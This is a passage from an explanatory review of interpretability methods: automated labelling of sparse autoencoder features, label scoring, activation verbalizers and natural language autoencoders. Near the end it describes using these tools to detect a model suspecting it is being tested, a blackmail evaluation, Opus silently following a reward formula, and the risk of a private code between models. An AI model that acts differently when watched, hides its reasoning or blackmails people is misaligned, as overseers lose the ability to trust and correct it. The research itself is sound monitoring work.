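To test a description, the researchers had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured whether the feature responded more to these than to random photographs. With Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, the feature responded more to a picture drawn from a steering description 67.5 percent of the time. The figure was 79.1 percent for descriptions written from the images that most activated the feature, and 83.8 percent for descriptions produced by steering the feature while showing the model those images. In a separate check on 1,000 features, descriptions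 produced by steering with random directions scored 43.9 percent, slightly worse than chance, so the descriptions from real features do depend on the feature.

Steering was most useful when something else often appeared alongside the concept. For one feature, the description based on activating images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the one based on steering was about dense, thin branches with dark berries. Among the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most, 125 were described as animals from activating images with highlighted regions but as backgrounds from steering. That proportion isn't an error rate for all features, because the researchers chose these 300 for their large score differences.

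Even without steering, a model can describe something in the white image that isn't there. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank white space, but the largest described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". This is a confabulation, a specific claim that nothing in the input or activation supports, and the prompt may have encouraged it by mentioning a highlighted element. The largest version also gave the best steering descriptions overall, so it is still necessary to check what a bigger model writes when no feature is active.

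Another option is to ask about one property at a time. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and approximates the language model's answer as a simple linear calculation on the image's activations. This gives a direction for each possible answer, already named by that answer, though someone has to think of the question first. Using 16 images, the approximation picked the right colour out of four 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the full model.

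### Different starting points

A description such as "adds snow" can mislead readers by implying that the direction adds snow to any image. The fall from 66 to 39 percent when Schwettmann and colleagues changed the kind of scene shows this risk. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) argues that a single direction can work everywhere only if the latent space is organised to allow it, and proposes finding directions separately around each starting code. In Stable Diffusion, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) found directions that had the same effect, such as zooming out, on different images, but only within one text prompt, and each prompt had its own set.

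How far an image is moved along a direction matters too. Shen and colleagues found that faces stopped looking like the same person when moved too far from the boundary, and *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) reports that long straight paths end in distorted images. Following a curve avoided the distortion but introduced other changes. For example, a path meant to zoom in on a dog also moved the dog to the centre.

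Showing the describer several starting points is a sensible precaution. In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet several image pairs for each direction it labelled, using directions found for prompts such as "picture of a monster". Their user studies tested whether the resulting images were diverse and useful, not whether the labels were right. If a direction has only been tried on lakes, "adds snow to lake scenes" is a safer description than "adds snow".

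### Seeing what is usually there

Newer multimodal models still tend to give the usual answer even when an image shows something else. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents 554 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one altered to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, counted correctly in 91.6 percent of the normal images but only 49.5 percent of the altered ones. People counted correctly in 97.5 percent of the altered images. When the models were wrong, they gave the usual number 77 percent of the time.

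Counting parts in one image differs from comparing a row of images, so the error rate for traversals could be quite different. But traversals can produce images unlike anything in the training data, where the habit of giving the usual number would do the most harm. The models overlooked missing parts especially often, giving the usual number for about two-thirds of the images with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added. A description of a direction that removes a chair leg might therefore not mention the leg. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised their accuracy by only 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason before answering raised it by 3.8.

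## Labelling features from the inputs that activate them

Traversals and steering show what happens when someone moves along a direction, but researchers usually label an SAE feature by collecting inputs that activate it and asking a language model what those inputs have in common. An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to read through, so researchers have automated both writing and checking the labels.

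### How the pipeline works

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built an early version for vision models, called MILAN. They took about 20,000 neurons and found the 15 images that most activated each one, with the responsible regions highlighted. For each neuron, three Mechanical Turk workers described what the regions had in common, and MILAN learned from their answers to describe new neurons. It looks for the description *d* with the highest value of:

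log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

Here *E* is the set of highlighted regions. The first term is higher for descriptions that a person would likely write for these regions. The second favors descriptions that people rarely write for other neurons. In the paper's main example, a neuron responded to patches of grass near animals but not to other grass, a distinction the label "grass" would miss. MILAN made some odd mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

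In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and then score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The vast majority scored poorly. One likely reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them.

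Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to SAE features, which tend to be easier to describe than neurons. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record where each feature activates. They used 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. For each feature, pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it activates.
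3. Mark the activating tokens, list how strongly each one activates the feature, and ask a language model for a short description of the pattern. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.
4. Give a language model the label and some new snippets, and measure how well it can predict which of them activate the feature.

For one feature, the snippets included "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The label described prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often involving a return or reversal. Writing labels for a million features this way would cost about $200.

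The pipeline can only label features that activate on the text used in the first step. In one SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15 percent of the features at each layer never activated on the 10 million tokens, so the model that writes the labels had no examples to work from.

### Scoring a label

Researchers use three main scores, which differ in what the scoring model has to predict from the label.

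| Score | What the scoring model receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a text | How strongly the feature activates at each token |
| Detection | The label and a text | Whether the feature activates anywhere in the text |
| Fuzzing | The label and a text with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature |

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation, in which a language model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship. If a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 0 and the predictions are 0, 0, 9 and 3, the correlation is 0.94.

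Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives to simulation. Both methods measure the share of correct answers, and guessing gets about half right. In one of their tests, the median label scored 76 percent on fuzzing and 74 percent on detection, compared with 51 percent for labels assigned at random. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama cost about $600 to $700 with either method and at least $3,600 with simulation. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

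A label can do well on one score and badly on another. One feature's label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90 percent on fuzzing but only 43 percent on detection, worse than guessing. The scoring model could recognise "is needed" as that kind of verb when it was already marked in a sentence. But the label was too vague to pick out the right sentences without the marks, since almost any sentence contains a verb that might qualify.

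### A label that fits every example

Suppose a feature activates only on text about huskies in snow. A researcher runs 100,000 text snippets through the model. Of these, 1,000 are about dogs, including 40 about huskies in snow. The researcher shows a language model the 20 snippets that activate the feature most strongly, and it writes the label "dogs".

| Test of the label "dogs" | Snippets | Correct predictions |
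|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest examples | 20 | 20 |
| The 40 activating snippets and 40 random others | 80 | 80 |
| The 40 activating snippets and 40 about other dogs | 80 | 40 |
| All the snippets about dogs | 1,000 | 40 |

The label fits every example and gets a perfect detection score when the other snippets are random. The second row assumes that none of the 40 random snippets is about a dog, which is likely because fewer than one in 100 of the non-activating snippets are about dogs. But someone who relied on the label would be wrong about 960 of the 1,000 snippets about dogs. The label has a recall of 100 percent, because it describes everything that activates the feature, and a precision of 4 percent, because only 4 percent of what it describes activates the feature.

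Real scores have the same weakness. Paulo and colleagues note that most features activate on less than 0.1 percent of the text, so random non-activating snippets rarely resemble the activating ones. A test with random snippets therefore can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. They suggest taking some of the non-activating snippets from text that activates similar features, which would be like adding the 40 snippets about other dogs.

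Labelling a feature from only its strongest examples can also make the label too narrow. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things, but a wider sample showed that the feature also responded to "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Fuzzing accuracy was 80 percent for the narrow label and 95 percent for one based on the wider sample. Scoring both labels only on the strongest examples would have hidden this difference.

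A wider sample usually gives better labels, but not always. For a feature that responded to food, and often to leftovers, Llama wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, apparently because of the weaker examples in the wider sample. That label scored 57 percent on fuzzing, compared with 89 percent for the label from the strongest examples.

### Features that miss matching text

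If a feature doesn't activate on text that fits its label, the label may be too broad, or the feature may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these two causes by testing each feature without using a label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate the feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it.

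The husky feature would do well on this test, because GPT-4.1-mini would write more texts about huskies in snow and they would activate the feature. But its label, "dogs", is too general. If a feature activated on only half of the new texts about huskies in snow, its sensitivity would be 0.5, and even the label "huskies in snow" would be too broad. In early trials, adding automatically written labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this was because some of the labels were too general.

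They tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, only 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. But they had left out rare features and those that stopped activating when their examples were shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled remained, probably including many of the simpler ones.

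To check that GPT-4.1-mini's texts were good matches for the original examples, people compared some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with those examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of these texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate the feature. The failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than the texts. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, so adding features to get more specific concepts may make each label less dependable.

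### What a feature does to the output

The inputs that activate a neuron may not show what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter or counting sentences.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tests two ways of labelling features by their effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each possible next token. A language model then labels the feature from the highest-scoring tokens. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model runs and bases the label on the tokens whose scores change most. Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly were typically better at describing what activates it but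 worse at describing its effect on generated text. Combining all three methods gave the best results on both.

Some features are much easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, because it activates wherever the model is likely to produce text about reputation next.

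A feature's input and output sides can also have different but related meanings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe a feature that activates on words such as "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely". Labelling it "cats" would mislead readers about what it does, while "affection" would mislead them about when it activates. Of the features that had reliable labels on both sides, 70.7 percent had input and output meanings that weren't equivalent. A good entry for such a feature needs two phrases, such as "responds to cats" and "promotes affectionate words".

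### Testing and revising a label

A person who suspected that "dogs" was too broad would try some poodles. Liu and colleagues built an agent called DAFI that works in a similar way. An agent is a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. DAFI drafts a label and gets two sets of test prompts: some that fit the label and should activate the feature, and some near misses that shouldn't. The label's input score combines the share *a* of fitting prompts that activate the feature with the share *b* of near misses that don't:

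input score = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

If the fitting prompts covered dogs as broadly as the snippets in the invented example, "dogs" would have an *a* of 0.04. Even if no near miss activated the feature (*b* = 1), "dogs" would score only about 0.08, while "huskies in snow" could score 1. DAFI revises the label and tests it again for up to ten rounds. It also tests a label for the feature's effect on the output and a statement of how the two labels are connected.

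DAFI's average input score on 100 features from Gemma 2 2B was 91.4 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for SAGE, an earlier agent. DAFI's first drafts scored 82.1 percent, so revising them added about nine points. Some of that gain may come from choosing whichever draft happened to score best, because DAFI revises its labels using the same kind of score that is later used to evaluate them. DAFI scored 66.7 percent for describing effects on the output, compared with 27.8 percent for TokenChange.

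This kind of testing takes a lot of computation. DAFI used about 760,000 tokens per feature, including its work on effects. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, reached an input score of 94 percent on 25 features when Liu and colleagues didn't limit its budget, but used 13.3 million tokens per feature. Agents therefore seem best suited to checking a few important labels, such as those a hospital or regulator intends to rely on.

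### Reading the label from the feature's direction

All of these methods except VocabProj require running inputs through the model to see when a feature activates or what it changes. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a verbalizer, a version of Gemma 3, to write a label from the feature's direction alone. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt asking what the feature means. Partway through the verbalizer's layers, *SAEVerbalizer* adds the feature's direction to the activations at several of the prompt's tokens, as in steering, usually scaled to a fifth of those activations' average length.

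The researchers trained the later layers on up to 48,000 features paired with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels.

A language model then judged whether the verbalizer's labels for new features agreed with those on Neuronpedia. Labels from the largest verbalizer, which has 27 billion parameters, agreed for 52.3 percent of a broad sample. Among features whose existing labels met a stricter quality standard, they agreed for 56.1 percent of a sample from the whole SAE and 80.5 percent of those from the start of its feature list, which the SAE's training had favoured. Before training, the same model's labels agreed for less than 3 percent of features. The trained verbalizer also worked on a different SAE for the same layer without further training.

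Agreement with the Neuronpedia labels doesn't show that a label is correct, because those labels come from activating examples and can be wrong in all the ways described above. A verbalizer trained on flawed labels like "dogs" would learn to write similar ones. The researchers also removed features with poor labels from both the training and the test sets, so the results provide little evidence about features that are hard to describe.

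In some of the disagreements, the verbalizer's description fits better. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the feature consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever", which is what the verbalizer wrote. When the researchers added the directions for "exhaustion and fatigue" and "deadlines and timeframes" together, the verbalizer wrote "deadlines and exhaustion". It clearly gets some information from the directions and can draft labels quickly, but someone still has to test those drafts on inputs.

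### Asking people to check

Non-experts can check many labels too, if someone shows them the right inputs. Earlier studies usually showed people a neuron's strongest examples and asked whether the label fitted. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall. For example, people who saw 20 huskies in snow would approve of the label "dogs", even if the neuron didn't respond to other dogs.

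In *Beyond Top Activations*, the later version of that paper, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead gave Mechanical Turk workers a label and 15 images and asked them to select the images that showed the concept. The workers didn't have to know anything about neurons. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations, including on images that activated it weakly or not at all.

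Doing this for all 50,000 images in the dataset would have cost about $600 per label. To save money, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to choose the most informative images, and then corrected for the uneven sampling. They also had to deal with workers giving the wrong answer about 23 percent of the time, which can produce more false sightings than real ones when a concept is rare.

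Suppose a concept appears in 5 percent of images, and two out of three workers say it is in a particular image. A majority vote would count it as present. If workers make mistakes independently, the probability of this result is 3 × 0.77² × 0.23, or 0.41, when the concept is there and 3 × 0.23² × 0.77, or 0.12, when it isn't. Bayes' rule combines these with the 5 percent starting point:

(0.05 × 0.41) / (0.05 × 0.41 + 0.95 × 0.12) ≈ 0.15

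There is only a 15 percent chance that the concept is present. The researchers used probabilities like this one instead of votes. In their main results, they replaced the 5 percent starting point with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

With these savings, Oikarinen and colleagues could test five labelling methods on 200 neurons in two image classifiers for $2,160. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of about 0.21. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models to write labels, averaged 0.11 and 0.10. When the researchers calculated the scores without SigLIP's estimates in the starting point, Linear Explanations scored only 0.13 on one classifier and 0.10 on the other.

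These scores are low. If the husky feature were either on or off, the label "dogs" would correlate with it at 0.20 over the 100,000 snippets, about the same as the best method's average. The researchers think the language-model methods did worse partly because they rely on the strongest examples, which makes their labels too specific. Linear Explanations chooses a label that fits the whole range of activations. Labels for SAE features might score higher, since neurons are more often polysemantic, but the study didn't test SAE features.

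Crowdworkers can only check concepts they recognise, so this method may favour simple labels. Checking a label such as "irregular tumour margin" would require radiologists, who would cost far more than the five cents per task paid here.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

An automated score is evidence for a label only if getting that score requires the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this with simple rules that ignored both the label and the words in the snippets. The main test used 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small.

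Each run typically contained 20 activating snippets and five non-activating ones. In the activating snippets, the software marked only tokens on which the feature was fairly strong. In the non-activating snippets, it marked random tokens, but it based the number of marks on all the tokens in the activating snippets that activated the feature, even weakly. As a result, the non-activating snippets averaged 3.6 marks and the activating ones only 1.9. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code.

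One rule used the known number of marks in the non-activating snippets and answered "no" for every snippet with that many. It was right 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that were given the labels. Both figures weight activating and non-activating snippets equally. Another rule, which didn't have the number in advance, reached 90.2 percent on 500 new features, compared with 84.4 percent for the language models.

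Simulation can have a similar problem. Neuronpedia's snippets for these features are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is on the middle token in 91.3 percent of the activating snippets. Always predicting an activation there gives an average correlation of 0.73 without using the label.

The language models may not have used these shortcuts. When Chen gave both groups of snippets the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 49.9 percent. Chen could rerun only one of the two original scoring models, Llama 3.1 70B, and its accuracy hardly changed. In the original test, the other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating snippet when its middle token was unmarked, so it may have relied partly on position. Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong.

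The scores are harder to interpret. A fuzzing score of 84 percent is weaker evidence for a label than it seems, because counting marks would have scored higher. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite tests in which features from untrained, random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 neurons had high error rates, and that causal tests gave them little support.

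Swapping labels between features is a simple way to check whether a score depends on the label. Chen cut new snippets at random positions, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in them, and had a commercial model called Jev simulate 49 features. The average correlation was 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with labels from other features. Most of the score therefore depended on the label, although a correlation of 0.33 means the labels were far from complete descriptions. Chen recommends that researchers publish, alongside every score, the best score possible without the label.

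## Translating a single activation into prose

A label describes one feature, but the activation at a single word usually contains many features. A reader would have to combine a long list of labels to find out what the model represents at that word. A verbalizer takes the whole activation and describes it in anything from one word to several paragraphs. Researchers call the model that produced the activation the target.

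### Putting an activation into a prompt

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target, because the two copies share a latent space. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target on some text and save its activation at one token, usually the last.
2. Give the copy a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is".
3. While the copy processes this prompt, replace its activation at one position with the saved one.
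4. Let the copy continue writing.

If the original text was about the Eiffel Tower, the copy might continue with "Paris", even though it never received that text. With Patchscopes, researchers typically insert the activation at each layer of the copy in turn and collect an answer each time. They count the result as correct if any of the answers is right, which makes a high score easier to get.

Other researchers train the verbalizer to answer questions. The LatentQA dataset, made for this purpose, contains conversations in which an earlier instruction reveals the right answer. In one conversation, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, and then asks for a thought-provoking idea. Given the target's activations from this conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, the verbalizer learns to answer that the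 assistant presents logical paradoxes. Later verbalizers called activation oracles first train on a simpler task, such as reproducing the text that came before an activation, and then on answering questions.

Asking a question lets a researcher target a specific property, but the question also gives the verbalizer a clue. If someone asks whether the target has taken the user for a Russian speaker, the verbalizer can guess "yes" without finding anything about Russian in the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several activation oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction. When the researchers asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a reason involving memorable brand names.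 Training on questions also requires examples with known answers, which nobody has for most of what an activation contains.

### Rebuilding the activation from the text

The same researchers, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a description *z*. The reconstructor, *R*, receives only the description and tries to turn it back into the activation. Training makes this error as small as possible, on average over a large number of activations:

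‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

An NLA rebuilds an activation from a few paragraphs of text, whereas an SAE uses a list of features. The verbalizer's prompt contains instructions to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one token. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final linear step that produces the rebuilt activation.

To report how well this works, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

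FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose the activation (0.6, 0.8) is reconstructed as (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the average error were also 0.08, and always guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.4, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

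An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because a language model doesn't normally receive an activation from one of its later layers in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. For a snippet about Korean history that ended with "Annals of the Jos", Opus's list included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty and the fact that the text was a formal historical chronicle. The verbalizer learned to produce summaries like this from the target's activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Opus was given only the text, so its summaries were guesses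 about what the target would represent.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to smaller errors. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the verbalizer's current descriptions. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 after a day and a half of training on 16 high-end chips.

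Nothing in the reconstruction error favours readable text. The two models could settle on a private code, and in some early runs without a warm start the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The reward therefore includes a penalty as well. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), a commentary on the method, describes two terms, which one can write as:

reward = −log ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² − β × KL

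KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of a reference model, normally the verbalizer as it was before reinforcement learning. β sets the weight of the penalty.

To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the writing got steadily worse during training.

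The descriptions also became more informative. The researchers ran five tests in which they knew what information the activation should contain, and scores improved for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. The researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so these scores don't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond what is in the text.

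### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found that the model represents possible rhymes at the end of the first line, before writing the second. The NLA's description of Opus's activation at the line break repeated the word "rabbit" many times, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this was related to what Opus wrote next.

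They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations, and subtracting the first from the second gave a direction, Δ. They then steered Opus along this direction at the line break only:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

This adds an arrow that points along Δ and is α times as long as the original activation. In one case, the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

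The edit worked about half the time. Once α reached 0.5, no completion ended in "rabbit", but fewer than 80 percent ended in "mouse" or "house". Other completions were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Opus's behaviour did not change when the researchers replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, instead of adding a direction to it.

This is decent evidence that the "rabbit" part of the description is connected to the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction may have just made Opus more likely to write "mouse", without changing any plan.

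Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered as before. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't add anything about odd numbers, so it probably changed how Opus represented the situation. However, the behaviour itself depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of Opus.

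Both experiments tested a few words in much longer descriptions, and other parts of those descriptions were wrong. For example, the NLA's descriptions for the couplet referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which wasn't in the prompt.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. The text supported 64 percent of the claims about themes, 28 percent of those about named people or things, and 24 percent of those about details.

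False claims were usually still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source on Korean history that the passage didn't mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning even as the FVE rose, because a good reconstruction does not require true sentences.

The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token's activation were more often true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. Such repetition isn't independent confirmation, since neighbouring activations come from the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all. Deleting a true claim from a description also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The researchers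 recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking specific facts against the input.

None of these checks covers a description's claims about what the model is thinking, such as "the model suspects this is a test", because there is no text to compare them with. The best the researchers could do was change how likely Opus was to suspect a test and see whether the descriptions changed too. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of them referred to a test.

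The results were in the expected direction. The method flagged 4 percent of the transcripts in which people used the coding tool Claude Code for real work. It flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, including seven where Opus never wrote anything about being tested. The rate rose when the researchers steered Opus towards its representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to look more like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 tests where the researchers tried it.

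These results are encouraging, but two of the three comparisons also changed the text that Opus received. A description might contain the word "benchmark" because the question looks like a benchmark question, however Opus interpreted its situation. The steering result is stronger in this respect, but it shows only that the verbalizer can detect a direction the researchers added. The rates also don't measure degrees of belief. On a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer responses than a simple check of what Opus had written.

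### Attempts to reduce confabulation

The warm start is an obvious possible cause, since it trains the verbalizer on another model's guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes experiments that changed those guesses for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning completely removed this sentence from the verbalizer's descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence took up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens, and because it was always the same, it didn't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, only 0.6 percent of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps.

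False statements were much harder to remove. In another experiment, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries, though it usually still quoted the text's last word correctly.

| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

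With normal summaries, reinforcement learning made the descriptions less accurate, whereas Anthropic had found little change. The Qwen experiments used a smaller model, less training data and a different judge, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters most. The two versions may have reached nearly the same FVE because most of it comes from the last paragraph of a description, which is about the final token. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67.

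*NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* (2026) reports that subtracting a small amount from the reward for every token shortened descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations by about 40 percent and lowered the FVE by only 0.015. Shorter descriptions give readers fewer claims to check, but the remaining claims aren't necessarily more accurate.

A more direct approach is to reward the verbalizer for getting facts right. Software finds the names and numbers in a description and calculates what share of them appear in the input. If a description contains "Seoul" and "1519" but the input contains only "1519", the share is 0.5. In a trial on Qwen 3.6 27B, adding this to the reward raised the share from 0.12 to 0.42 over 800 steps, while the FVE barely changed (0.413 to 0.419). Most of the names and numbers still didn't appear in the input. The added reward also improves only the accuracy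 of details about the input, which a reader can usually look up anyway.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

A description can be correct and still mislead people about the target model. Suppose the target is given a question about the currency of the United States, and a verbalizer given its activation outputs "dollar". The target may have represented the dollar. But the activation may have contained only "United States" and "currency", and the verbalizer, which is itself a language model, may have inferred "dollar" from its own knowledge.

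In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. They began with six kinds of fact that earlier studies had used to test verbalizers, including countries' currencies and athletes' sports. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activation. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

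| Target and verbalizer | Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes | Baseline with only the input text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither verbalizer beat the baseline on average. The target and the verbalizer were versions of the same model and stored much the same facts, so a right answer on this test could have come from either one.

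The activations also contained enough of the input text for a verbalizer to answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained another model to recover the input text from Llama 3's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama 3 answer the questions from the recovered text. This copy got 82 percent of the currencies right, compared with 79 percent for the trained verbalizer. For athletes' sports, the copy scored 76 percent and the verbalizer 84 percent.

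The follow-up test gave the target knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. The researchers made up people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained Llama 3 on biographies of these people and interviews with them, and then used verbalizers that had never seen this material. In one version, the details fitted the associations people might have with each name. In another, the researchers shuffled the details among the people. In the last, they invented the details as well as the names. The results for home country were:

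| Details the target had learned | Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes | Baseline with only the input text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 72% | 17% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy collapsed in the other two rows, where the answer could no longer be guessed from the name, so the 72 percent is not good evidence that the verbalizer can read information stored in the target. With invented details, both methods scored zero on all six attributes. In the shuffled version, Patchscopes scored 24 percent on sports and 27 percent on board games, probably because there are few common answers and it makes one attempt per layer.

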